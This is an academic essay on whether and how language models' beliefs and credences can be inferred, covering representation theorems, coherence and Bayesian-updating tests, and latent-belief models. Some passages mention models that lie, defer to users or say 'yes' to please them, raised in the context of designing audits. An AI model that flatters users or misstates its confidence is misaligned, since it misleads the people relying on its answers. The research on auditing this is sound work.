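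Economists rule out insincerity in people by paying them for honest forecasts, but this is harder to do with a model. In one scheme that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, a forecaster who announces a credence of x earns 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² if it doesn't. Someone whose real credence is 0.2 can expect 84 cents for announcing 0.2 but only 68 cents for announcing 0.6, and no announcement has a higher expected payoff than the truth. But the scheme works only if the forecaster wants to maximise expected earnings, which is the assumption in doubt when a model has just refused a profitable bet.

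The model may also have no belief to interpret. Yamin and colleagues warn that a stated probability may just be text, unconnected to anything else the model says or decides. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that move around simple worlds described in text. Its measurements could distinguish a model that lacked some information from one that had it and didn't act on it, but they didn't show what caused each failure.

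An interpreter determined to find the model rational will never conclude that its answers are unconnected, because some desire would always explain the refusal. Meacham and Weisberg show how easily this happens with people. Many shoppers will drive across town to save ten dollars on groceries that cost $50, but not on a computer that costs $2,295. We could say that they get a special satisfaction from a large percentage discount, and perhaps some do. But if we add a new desire every time someone seems irrational, then in Meacham and Weisberg's words "utility is just the residue of preference once belief is factored out", and it is trivial that people maximise it.

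Still, looking for the sense in odd behaviour can be useful. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, mentions two ideas that came from doing this with people: satisficing, which is settling for a good enough option, and rational inattention, which is ignoring information that isn't worth the effort. These ideas apply to many situations, so we can check them against choices other than the ones that suggested them. But if we invent a taste for discounts to explain one shopping trip, we have no other evidence for it.

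Some tests of rationality hardly depend on what the model believes. Suppose we offer it 2 points if it rains and 1 point if it doesn't, and it gives up nothing by accepting. Accepting is better than refusing in either case, so a model that wants points should accept, whatever its credence in rain. Decision theorists say that accepting dominates refusing, and *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* takes dominance as the most basic requirement on rational preference. Such a test is an exception to the first premise of the circularity argument, because the auditor doesn't need to know how likely the model thinks rain is. The auditor still has to assume that the model understood the offer and wants points.

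### Working out beliefs from choices

The refused bet leaves two unknowns, the model's credence and how much it values points. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* discusses this as the problem of determining belief and desire simultaneously. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a solution in 1926. He begins with what he calls an ethically neutral proposition, one that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a certain coin will land heads.

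Suppose Anna prefers a holiday to a book. We offer her a choice between "holiday if heads, book if tails" and "book if heads, holiday if tails". If she is indifferent, her credence in heads must be one half, because otherwise she would prefer the gamble that gives her the holiday on the likelier outcome. We can now use the coin to measure her desires. If we assign the holiday a utility of 1 and the book a utility of 0, any prize she values exactly as much as the coin gamble has a utility of 0.5, and we can use further gambles to find the utilities of other prizes.

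Once we have a scale of utilities, we can measure Anna's other credences. We might offer her the holiday if a certain horse wins a race, and the book if it loses. If she values this offer exactly as much as a prize with a utility of 0.6, her credence that the horse will win is 0.6. At every step we assume she ranks gambles by their expected utility. If she gives too much weight to small chances, we may still get a number, but it will not be her credence.

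The American statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known result of this kind in 1954. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, Savage treats an act as anything that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Going for a stroll without an umbrella, for example, leads to a very comfortable stroll if it is dry and a miserable one if it rains. He assumes that a person has preferences over all such acts, and that these preferences satisfy six axioms:

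- The person can compare any two acts, and never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.
- In comparing two acts, the person ignores any state in which both have the same outcome. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- The person ranks outcomes in the same order whichever state is actual.
- The event on which the person would rather stake a prize doesn't depend on what the prize is.
- The person is not indifferent between all acts.
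- It is possible to divide up the states so finely that changing an act's outcome in any one part never overturns a strict preference.

Savage proved that there is then exactly one probability function P which, together with a utility function u, ranks the person's acts by expected utility:

U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) × P(s),

where f is an act, f(s) is its outcome in state s, and the sum covers all the states. The utility function is also unique, except that we can choose its zero and its unit, as we can for temperature.

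Savage's fifth axiom excludes a model that is indifferent between all outcomes. Savage defined "more likely" by preference, so finding rain more likely than snow means preferring to stake a prize on rain. Someone who is indifferent between all outcomes has no such preferences, so on this definition they don't find anything more likely than anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such a person would surely still be able to have opinions about the weather.

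Savage's axioms are about preferences, and we can often check them without attributing any beliefs. The economist Maurice Allais devised an example in the 1950s that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as a lottery with 100 tickets. Many people choose $2,400 for certain over a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the remaining one. But when the options are $2,400 on 34 tickets or $2,500 on 33, and nothing on the rest, many of the same people choose the $2,500. The two decisions differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay, and within each decision those tickets pay the same whichever option one takes. The sure-thing principle therefore requires people to choose the safer option both times or the riskier option both times, and no assignment of utilities to the sums of money would justify switching.

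A defender of these choices could say that winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is worse than simply winning nothing. If these are different outcomes, the choices don't violate the axiom. People may well feel this way. But unless we limit how finely we may distinguish outcomes, we can explain away any violation in the same way.

### Different minds, same choices

Someone can satisfy all the axioms even if their mind doesn't contain the probabilities and utilities that the theorem provides. Meacham and Weisberg note that we could likewise represent a cash machine as a bank clerk with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes is an expected utility maximiser until a blow to the head gives him the credences and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences between actions unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it,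 but still chooses to keep her safe. Savage's theorem would assign him the same probabilities and utilities as before, though they no longer describe what he thinks or wants.

An interpretationist would reply that such a mind is impossible, because beliefs and desires can't diverge that far from choices. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this is an additional claim about minds, which the theorem doesn't prove.

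The theorem also guarantees less uniqueness than it seems to. There is only one *probability function* that fits the preferences, but many other functions fit them too if we drop the requirement that people maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg's example replaces each probability p below 1 with

f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2.

This turns a probability of 0.5 into 0, 0.6 into 0.5, and 0.9 into 8. The new numbers aren't probabilities, since they can be negative or greater than 1. But they put propositions in the same order, and with a suitably different decision rule, they lead to the same choices.

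The philosopher Lyle Zynda responded to this problem in 2000 by treating all such functions as different descriptions of a single state of mind, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe a single temperature. On his view, only the features that all the descriptions share are real. It can be a fact that someone thinks rain more likely than snow, but not that they think it *much* more likely. Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. Someone choosing between a prize if 2 + 2 = 4 and the same prize if George W. Bush is an alien would decide at once. They might have to think about it if the choice were between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The obvious explanation is that the credences in the first pair are far apart and those in the second are close together. If this is right, the size of a credence is real, but preferences alone don't reveal it.

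The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* accept that the theorem leaves other representations open, but suggest that expected utility best explains preferences that satisfy the axioms. That is a reasonable reply, but it makes expected utility one hypothesis among several, and Meacham and Weisberg point out that other theories predict human choices better. One is cumulative prospect theory, on which people feel losses more than gains and misjudge the weight of small and large probabilities. Ramsey seems to have reconsidered what his numbers described. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he gave up the psychological reading of probability and treated probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we maximise expected utility.

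### Telling aims from irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that more observations wouldn't settle what an agent wants and how well it reasons, even if we knew exactly what it would do in every situation.

They describe an agent by its reward function and its planner. The reward function, R, scores every action in every situation and represents what the agent wants. The planner, p, takes a reward function and produces a policy, π, which specifies what the agent does in each situation. All of the agent's skill and biases belong to the planner. An observer who knows the policy has to find a planner and a reward function that would produce it, so that p(R) = π.

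Without further assumptions, any reward function is compatible with the policy π, because some planner ignores the reward and produces π anyway. For example, a man who visits the dentist twice a year may want healthy teeth, but he may also want rotten teeth or a large stamp collection and be very bad at getting what he wants.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the planner and the reward function. By this measure, three absurd explanations are among the simplest available. In the first, the agent wants nothing and the planner just outputs the policy. In the second, the agent wants only to do whatever it does in each situation, and it always succeeds. In the third, the agent wants to avoid doing whatever it does, and it always fails.

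They also show that simplicity can't separate a sensible explanation from its mirror image. Take a sensible pair, p and R. Reverse the reward function, so that everything the agent wanted is now something it wants to avoid, and call the result −R. Then reverse the planner, so that it treats every reward function as if it were the opposite one. This defines −p by the rule (−p)(R) = p(−R). Putting the two together gives

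(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

The two reversals cancel out, and the agent behaves exactly as before. In this version the man at the dentist wants rotten teeth and consistently does the opposite of what would rot them. A program that describes him this way needs to be only slightly longer than one that describes him sensibly, because it adds only two changes of sign.

These results depend on the programming language used to measure an explanation's length, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as changing a sign are short. They also give only informal arguments that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible account of people would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number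 affects what they will pay for something, and why it affects them more when they are buying chocolate than wine. The mirror-image result doesn't depend on those arguments.

Armstrong and Mindermann write about what agents want, but a similar reversal works for beliefs. A model that answers nearly every question in a quiz correctly may have true beliefs and say what it believes, or it may have false beliefs and say the opposite of what it believes. Nobody would take the second explanation seriously, but it fits the answers equally well.

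People do manage to agree about one another's aims and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. These assumptions are close to the principle of charity, but the argument for them is quite different from Davidson's and supports a much weaker principle. To rule out the mirror image, we have to assume that an agent doesn't systematically act against its own aims. We can still test whether its credences add up to 1 and whether it responds well to evidence, because we don't have to assume either.

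### Three grades of assumption

Some assumptions about rationality are stipulations that no data could overturn. If an auditor assumes that every choice a model makes maximises its expected utility, and can invent a new desire for each choice, then no behaviour could count against the assumption. Yamin and colleagues show how easily this can happen. They test whether a model's decisions could come from a nearly rational agent that held the probabilities the model reports. They allow the agent almost any desires, as long as the value of an action depends only on the action and on the facts, such as whether a patient is ill. If the value could also depend on the details of each case, they could explain any decision by saying that the model wanted to make that decision in that case.

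With that one restriction, the assumption has consequences that data can contradict. Take all the patients to whom a model gives a 30% chance of having a disease. If the reported 30% reflects all the model's information about whether they are ill, its treatment decisions shouldn't add any. So if the patients it decides to treat are ill more often than those it doesn't, the model can't be a nearly rational agent whose credence is 30%. Yamin and colleagues found discrepancies of this kind in clinical tasks, though they were small for the strongest models. A discrepancy could mean that the model is irrational or only that its report left something out. Passing doesn't show that a model is rational either, since one that reported numbers and chose treatments at random would also pass this part of the test.

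Other assumptions are entry conditions, meaning that if a system fails them, the auditor concludes that it has no beliefs. Davidson's version of charity is an entry condition, and Herrmann and Levinstein take a similar but more practical view of language models. They think that an internal state counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets certain standards, including coherence, and that if a model has no such states, it probably isn't useful to say that it has beliefs. An entry condition has content, because a model can fail it, but it limits what an audit can find. If coherence is an entry condition, the auditor can report that a model is slightly incoherent, or that it has no beliefs, but never that it has wildly incoherent beliefs. Someone who refuses to call a model irrational after a thousand inexplicable bets may be doing so because of what the word "belief" means.

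An auditor can also treat rationality as a working hypothesis and compare it with rivals on new data. Suppose we offer the model fifty bets on whether it will rain and try to explain its choices. It may have stable credences and dislike risk, it may refuse anything that looks like gambling, or it may go by the wording of the offer and ignore the odds. We then use each hypothesis to predict the next fifty choices. If the model accepts when the prize rises from 2 points to 20, and refuses again when the chance of rain falls, the first hypothesis does better than the others. If rewording the offer makes more difference than changing the odds, the first hypothesis does worse. Smolin and Wilder use a statistical version of this approach, and they have to restrict how beliefs can affect answers, since otherwise a single number could encode any behaviour.

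Interpretationism itself can be understood in this way, since how well the hypothesis of a rational believer explains a system's behaviour depends partly on the alternatives. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, compare this hypothesis with the idea that a language model, like a library or a photocopier, only passes on what people have written. They think the library idea is the worse explanation when a model invents a name for something new and keeps using it, because nobody in the training data used that name for that thing.

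Treating rationality as a working hypothesis is the best option for an auditor, because the test can then show that a model is rational in some respects and not in others. But a hypothesis that beats two poor rivals may still be wrong. And no amount of unseen data will rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror image, a model that wants to lose points and always picks the option least likely to lose them, because it makes the same predictions as the sensible explanation in every case. The auditor therefore needs at least one stipulation to exclude it.

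## Checking whether a model's stated probabilities fit together

An auditor can ask a model how likely several things are, treat the answers as its credences, and check them against the rules of probability. Asking is simpler than inferring credences from the model's bets, which requires assuming something about the model's preferences.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that the Mill Bridge will pass its next inspection and, in a separate conversation, a probability of 0.5 that it won't. These should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. If the model bought bets at prices matching its probabilities, it would pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if the bridge passes and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. It would spend £1.20 and get back exactly £1, whatever the inspectors find.

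*Dutch Books for Language Models* measures incoherence by dividing this guaranteed loss by the face value of the tickets, which here gives 0.20 ÷ 2 = 0.1. The result is also the distance to the nearest coherent answers. Changing 0.7 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.4 would make the answers coherent, and any other fix would also have to change at least one of them by 0.1 or more. The auditor doesn't need to know whether the bridge will pass, so the method works even for questions that nobody can answer yet.

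Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran such checks in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* and found that the judgments of the models of the time were often incoherent, breaking the rules in much the same ways as people do. Recent models pass the simplest checks. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven of them for the probabilities of a set of alternatives, exactly one of which must be true, such as three possible faults in a pump. For every model, the probabilities typically summed to within 0.02 of 1.

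### Harder questions and separate conversations

Potash's main test uses the law of total probability, which says that the probability of an event is the average of its probabilities in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. In one question, several sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often each has been right before. One of them, the *Vigoum Gazette*, reports that the plant will stay open. Given the records, the probability that the *Gazette* is a careful source is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the *Gazette* is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless, so the overall chance of closure has to be

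0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, then compared the model's direct answer about the plant with the answer implied by its other numbers. The gap between the two averaged 1.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Other models had larger gaps, particularly when a claim had several linked parts and the records described reliability in words instead of numbers. For every model, answers with large gaps were two to five times as far from the truth as answers with small gaps. An auditor can therefore use the gaps to find unreliable answers, whether or not the gaps show anything about belief.

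Some gaps come from unstable answers rather than conflicting judgments. To separate the two, Potash asked some questions in three wordings. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 had gaps of the same average size, but GLM's mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging across wordings would remove much of them. More of Gemini's gaps persisted, although the estimates are too rough to rank the two models with confidence.

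How coherent a model looks also depends on whether the questions come in one conversation or several. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses both and treats coherence within a single conversation as the weaker hypothesis. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, the incoherence of GPT-OSS-120B almost vanished when one prompt covered all 14 events. Random variation doesn't explain its incoherence across separate conversations, because 95 percent of its answers stayed the same in five repetitions. Irrelevant remarks, even a user's mention of having had coffee that morning, increased the incoherence.

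It is unclear whether asking the questions in one conversation or in separate ones is the better test of belief. A model that can see all its answers may simply make them add up, even if every one is a guess. Asking in separate conversations prevents this, but if each conversation has its own believer, the 0.7 and the 0.5 belong to different believers, and neither believer is incoherent. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends giving the model the same role in every question, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that different roles should agree. That solves the problem if the believer is the persona, but not if it is the model as it runs in one conversation.

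### Revising probabilities in response to evidence

Credences should also change in the right way when new evidence arrives. According to Bayes' theorem,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the claim is false).

If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and then receives evidence that is nine times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, its odds should go from 1:1 to 9:1, which is a probability of 0.9.

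*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tests this using the probabilities that models assign to words. In one example, the text describes a conversation about literature and continues "My favourite author is". The researchers recorded the probabilities the model gave to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as the next words, then inserted the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" and recorded them again. In separate runs, they named the author first and measured the probability the model gave to "social observers". From those probabilities they could calculate how far the odds between the two authors should have moved.

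Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed movements, both measured in log odds. A value of 1 would mean the two rise and fall together perfectly. The test covered 6,460 combinations of evidence, earlier conversation, and authors or other alternatives. The coefficient was 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model and 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model about a hundred times as large, and it generally rose with size in the five model families tested. The largest model had only about 14 billion parameters, which is small by present standards.

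A model can have a high correlation and still move too little, since one that always moved a third of the required amount would have a perfect coefficient. Every model moved too little. The Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters moved on average by 0.46 of the required amount, and a model that did this in the example above would go from 0.5 to about 0.73 instead of 0.9. The choice of measure can also reverse the conclusion. An earlier version of *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* measured the size of the error instead of the correlation, and by that measure larger models looked less Bayesian. Imran and colleagues suspect that measures of error penalise models for making more confident predictions.

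How closely a model follows Bayes' rule also depends on how it takes in the evidence. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to incorporate evidence, using the deviation from the Bayesian update, which they call the information processing gap. Some methods gave nearly Bayesian results, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb that the model had learned. Surprisingly, the rules of thumb often led to better performance on the task.

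Chen and colleagues conclude that the models misjudge how evidence relates to the world. Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.5 probability of being ill, and treats a test result as nine times as likely in ill patients as in healthy ones, when it is only twice as likely. Bayes' theorem would take the model to 0.9, although the right answer is 0.67. A model that stopped at 0.7 would be inconsistent with its own probabilities but much closer to the truth. An auditor testing for coherence should count this as a failure, but one who wants accurate diagnoses should probably not correct it.

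*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient to models in long interactions. In the early rounds, beliefs inferred from the models' internal states changed in a more Bayesian way than the models' stated beliefs. The updating got worse as the interactions went on.

### Changes of mind that one could predict

A rational believer shouldn't be able to predict which way their own credence will move. If I know that tomorrow I will be more confident that the bridge is cracked, I already have a reason to be more confident today. I may still know that my credence will change. Suppose it is 0.3, and there is a one-in-four chance that an inspector's report will raise it to 0.9 and a three-in-four chance that the report will lower it to 0.1. My expected credence after the report is

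0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3,

which is where I started. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. At every point, the average of its possible later values, given everything so far, equals its present value.

Falck and colleagues found that language models violate the martingale property in artificial tasks, such as generating random numbers, and concluded that the models are not Bayesian in general. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested for the property using ordinary common-sense questions and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The model answered the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each option at every step and averaged over many runs. The average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The shift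 mostly disappeared when the list began with five answers that the model had given independently.

Stable averages are necessary for a martingale but don't guarantee one. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6 in half the runs and rises from 0.4 to 0.6 in the other half, the average stays at 0.6, but anyone who saw the start of a run could predict its direction. It is also doubtful that these probabilities are credences about the question. The prompt asked for a list of answers and included a sample list of mixed letters to show the format. Kim and colleagues found that the model used the sample only for its layout. Even so, the probability of writing "B" as the fifth item on a list may depend on what such lists usually look like as well as on whether B is right.

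*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested the same principle and found the opposite mistake from the one Imran and colleagues found. Models searched for the best candidate among many combinations, and they changed their beliefs more in response to new data than a rational agent would. The researchers estimated some of those beliefs by having another language model read each model's reasoning and assign probabilities to the options. The apparent overreaction therefore depends partly on how accurately the second model estimated the first one's beliefs. The two studies used different models, tasks and ways of measuring credences, so they don't directly contradict each other.

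### When the question is at fault

All these tests assume that each number expresses the model's credence in the proposition the auditor had in mind. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to "the Mill Bridge is safe" and 0.5 to "the Mill Bridge is unsafe". It may have taken the first to mean safe for cars and the second to mean unsafe for at least some vehicles, including the heaviest lorries. If so, the sum of 1.2 reflects ambiguous wording rather than incoherence, because both claims could be true.

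Something similar happened in one of Potash's questions, about 300 batteries from two production lines. Technicians had chosen some to charge slowly, mostly from the older line. The question asked how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly regardless of its line. The correct answer was 0.605. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 0.6735, which is the proportion of the slowly charged batteries that kept their capacity. The model got every other part of the calculation right. Potash counts this as a failure to distinguish intervening from observing, but the model may have correctly answered a different question, about how likely a battery was to keep its capacity given that the technicians had chosen to charge it slowly.

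The auditor needs to limit this kind of charity, or no model will ever fail. As with the refused bet, the auditor could ask the model to restate the question, or word the question so that the second reading is impossible. Potash's rewordings were smaller changes, such as replacing "What is the probability that" with "How likely is it that", which would do little to correct a misreading.

Some researchers avoid the problem by making no claims about credences. *BASIL* (2025), a study of models that defer too readily to users, uses "beliefs" to mean the probabilities a model gives when asked, and doesn't assume that they correspond to anything inside it. A violation then shows only that the model's answers don't fit together. That is enough for someone deciding whether to rely on its forecasts, but an auditor looking for lies needs to compare the model's answers with what it believes. The auditor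 also can't treat incoherence itself as a sign of lying because, as Yamin and colleagues point out, one can truthfully report beliefs that break the rules of probability.

### Which models ought to be coherent

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether standards of rationality apply to language models at all, a question that comes before any test of whether models meet them. We don't call a toaster irrational, because those standards don't apply to it. Hofweber and colleagues argue that coherence standards apply to some language models and not to others, depending on how developers trained them.

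Their argument begins with the normativists' idea that a belief is defective if it is false. Other ways of representing the world can be false without being defective. Someone who imagines being a head chef, for example, hasn't made a mistake just because she isn't one. The internal states of a model that has only been pre-trained are supposed to help predict text, so a false state that improved prediction would not be defective. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that these states are not beliefs, even if they represent the world. There is also no reason for such a model to be coherent, since the text it has to predict is full of contradictions.

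Post-training can change this. If developers reward a model for truthful answers, its internal states acquire the function of being true, and they can then be beliefs. Training on text chosen for its truth, or connecting the model to a camera, might have the same effect. Beliefs with this function ought to be consistent, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true.

For credences, Hofweber and colleagues rely on a theorem that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. It measures inaccuracy by the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between a person's credences and the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. For the original example of 0.7 and 0.5, the scores are as follows:

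| Credences | If the bridge passes | If it doesn't pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The coherent pair is more accurate whatever happens. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative with this advantage. Anyone who aims at accuracy therefore has a reason to be coherent, even if they never bet.

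The weakest step is the claim that post-training gives a model the aim of truth. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that the people who rate a model's answers can reward only what they believe to be true. Raters may also reward answers for being pleasing, and it isn't obvious which aim the model's states would then acquire.

Imran and colleagues tested updating only in pre-trained models, so if the argument is right, their results don't show that any model was rational or irrational. Hofweber and colleagues go further and doubt that standards for updating apply even to current post-trained models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system that doesn't perceive anything. This seems too strict. If a user tells a model that an engineer has found a crack in the bridge, the model has learned something relevant in much the same way as a person who hears the news by telephone.

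Even when the standards apply to a post-trained model, its contradictions may come from accurately predicting the contradictory text it learned from. To find out, researchers would have to control how coherent the training text is. Hofweber and colleagues report that, in a related experiment, a model's probabilities reflected the degree of incoherence in its training data. This helps explain why a model is incoherent, but it doesn't make the model coherent, just as a person who learned contradictory beliefs from books still has contradictory beliefs.

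### Credences from yes and no

To say what a model's credences are, Hofweber and colleagues propose the Minimal Assent Connection. The idea is to ask "Is it the case that p?" and compare how likely the model is to agree and to disagree. Let as(p) be the total probability of answers that express agreement, such as "yes" and "sure", and ds(p) the total for answers that express disagreement. The model's credence in p is then

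cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose we ask a model whether the bridge will pass, and it has a 0.56 probability of agreeing, 0.24 of disagreeing and 0.20 of saying something else. Its credence that the bridge will pass is the probability of agreeing divided by the total probability of agreeing or disagreeing, which is 0.56 ÷ 0.80 = 0.7. When we ask whether the bridge will *not* pass, it has a 0.3 probability of agreeing and 0.3 of disagreeing, so its credence that the bridge will not pass is 0.5.

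The definition allows the model to be incoherent. A rational believer would agree with "not p" exactly as readily as it disagreed with "p", but Hofweber and colleagues deliberately treat this as a standard that a model can fail, as the one in the example does, and not as a requirement for having credences. An auditor can accidentally lose the ability to detect incoherence by asking only the first question and treating the share of "no" answers as the credence that the bridge won't pass. The two credences would then always add up to 1 because of how they were calculated.

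The method captures only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, and they say it won't work for models that can lie. This is a serious limit for audits. If a model says "yes" to please the user, the formula will count the answer as confidence.

### Do these numbers measure credences?

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) think that models may well have credences but that the evidence is inconclusive. They argue that even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may give wrong answers.

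The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to ask how confident it is. Since the model picks each word partly by chance, it might answer 75% now and 90% a moment later, so a single report is unreliable. Researchers can instead ask a factual question many times and count the answers. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 attempts, they might infer a credence of about 0.95. But these proportions depend on settings the user controls, particularly the temperature, which determines how strongly the model favours the most likely words.

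Changing the temperature can even create incoherence. Suppose exactly one of three bridges will close, and a model answering yes or no about each gives "yes" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 1, as they should. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for each bridge and rescales them so that each pair adds up to 1. The three "yes" probabilities become 0.5, 0.16 and 0.06, which add up to about 0.71, although the model itself hasn't changed. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and letting the program pick any word in proportion to its probability. In their view, this removes the distortion, but nobody has yet explained why the resulting proportions should match the model's credences.

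The remaining method uses the model's word probabilities directly, as Hofweber and colleagues do. Keeling and Street reject a formula of the same form because it ignores answers such as "probably" and "unlikely", which also express an attitude to the proposition. Suppose a model has a 0.90 probability of answering "probably", 0.09 of answering "no" and 0.01 of answering "yes". The formula gives a credence of 0.1, although the model will usually say that the proposition is probably true.

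Hofweber and colleagues leave such answers out because they want to test whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credences, and they couldn't do so if those expressions helped to determine the credences. That aim is sensible, but in this example it means ignoring most of the evidence. Including the answers is also hard, because there is no obvious way to combine a 0.7 probability of "yes" and a 0.12 probability of "probably" into a single number.

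Keeling and Street's last objection is that a model may give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", and there is no good reason to prefer one wording to the other. An auditor could average over many wordings, but that would produce a number even if the model had no single credence behind its answers.

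## Inferring one hidden belief from many answers and choices

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman call their version of interpretationism "objective interpretationism". On this view, belief depends on how well we can predict a system's actions by treating it as a rational believer. In a comment on the Substack newsletter pauldfr, Goldstein compares beliefs with tectonic plates. Geologists accept that plates exist because their best theory uses them to explain what geologists observe. In psychology the data are behaviour, so beliefs exist if the best theory of behaviour includes them. Goldstein and Lederman think that such beliefs are as real as tectonic plates, and that a system can have them without any structured representation inside it.

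Lederman and Mahowald earlier asked whether the hypothesis that a system is a rational believer explains its behaviour well. Goldstein and Lederman rely instead on prediction, which is easier to score, but they don't specify how good the predictions must be. Smolin and Wilder have carried out the fullest test of this kind on language models. They infer a single degree of belief from some of a model's answers about a case, then use it to predict the model's other answers about that case.

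### One number behind many answers

Suppose a model reads a patient's profile, and researchers ask it many questions that depend on whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. Smolin and Wilder assume that a single number, z, underlies all the answers about that patient. They interpret z, which runs from 0 to 1, as the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease. Each patient has a different z. They also assume that the answers are independent given z, so if we already knew z, learning one answer wouldn't help us predict the next.

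For a yes-or-no choice, they assume that

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β·logit(z), with β > 0,

where a = 1 means that the model says yes, and the logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds. Each question has its own α and β, which are the same for every patient. A large β means that the model switches abruptly from no to yes as its belief rises, and a small β means that it says yes only slightly more often. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −α/β, and the value of z at that point is its decision threshold for the question.

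Suppose that α is 2.2 and β is 2 for the question "Should this patient be screened?" The odds of a yes are then about nine times the square of the odds of disease. If z is 0.4, the odds of disease are 2 to 3, the odds of a yes are 4 to 1, and the model recommends screening with probability 0.8. If z is 0.1, it recommends screening with probability 0.1. The threshold, at which yes and no are equally likely, is a z of 0.25.

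The researchers never observe z, so they have to infer it from the model's other answers. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that z can only be 0.1 or 0.4 and that both are equally likely. The model recommends screening. It was eight times as likely to do so with a z of 0.4, so the probability that z is 0.4 rises from 1/2 to 8/9. Now we want to predict whether the model would accept a certain bet that the patient has the disease. If it accepts such bets half the time when z is 0.4 and one time in twenty when z is 0.1, our prediction before the screening answer would have been 0.275. After that answer it is

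8/9 × 0.5 + 1/9 × 0.05 = 0.45.

Smolin and Wilder do the same calculation for every value of z between 0 and 1, having first estimated how common each value is.

Yes-or-no choices alone would not determine the scale of z, because we could double the odds behind every z, adjust each α to match, and get the same predictions. To fix the scale, Smolin and Wilder also ask the model for a numerical probability and assume that these reports scatter around z, so a model with a z of 0.4 reports 0.4 on average.

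### Three tasks and sixteen prompts

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three tasks. In the first, the model reads the profile of a real person from an American health survey and judges whether that person has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judges whether one named player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads about two versions of a social-science survey experiment and judges which produced the higher average response.

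Each case comes with 16 prompts. Three ask how likely something is, and the model replies with a number, a range, or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 ask for a decision. One of these leaves the probability threshold to the model, and the other 12 present four thresholds in three ways each. For example, one prompt tells the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3 percent. Another sets the same threshold by describing a missed case as twice as bad as an unnecessary screening, and a third offers a bet that gains 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point otherwise. Anyone who wants the best average result should say yes to all three if their credence is above one third and no to all three if it is below.

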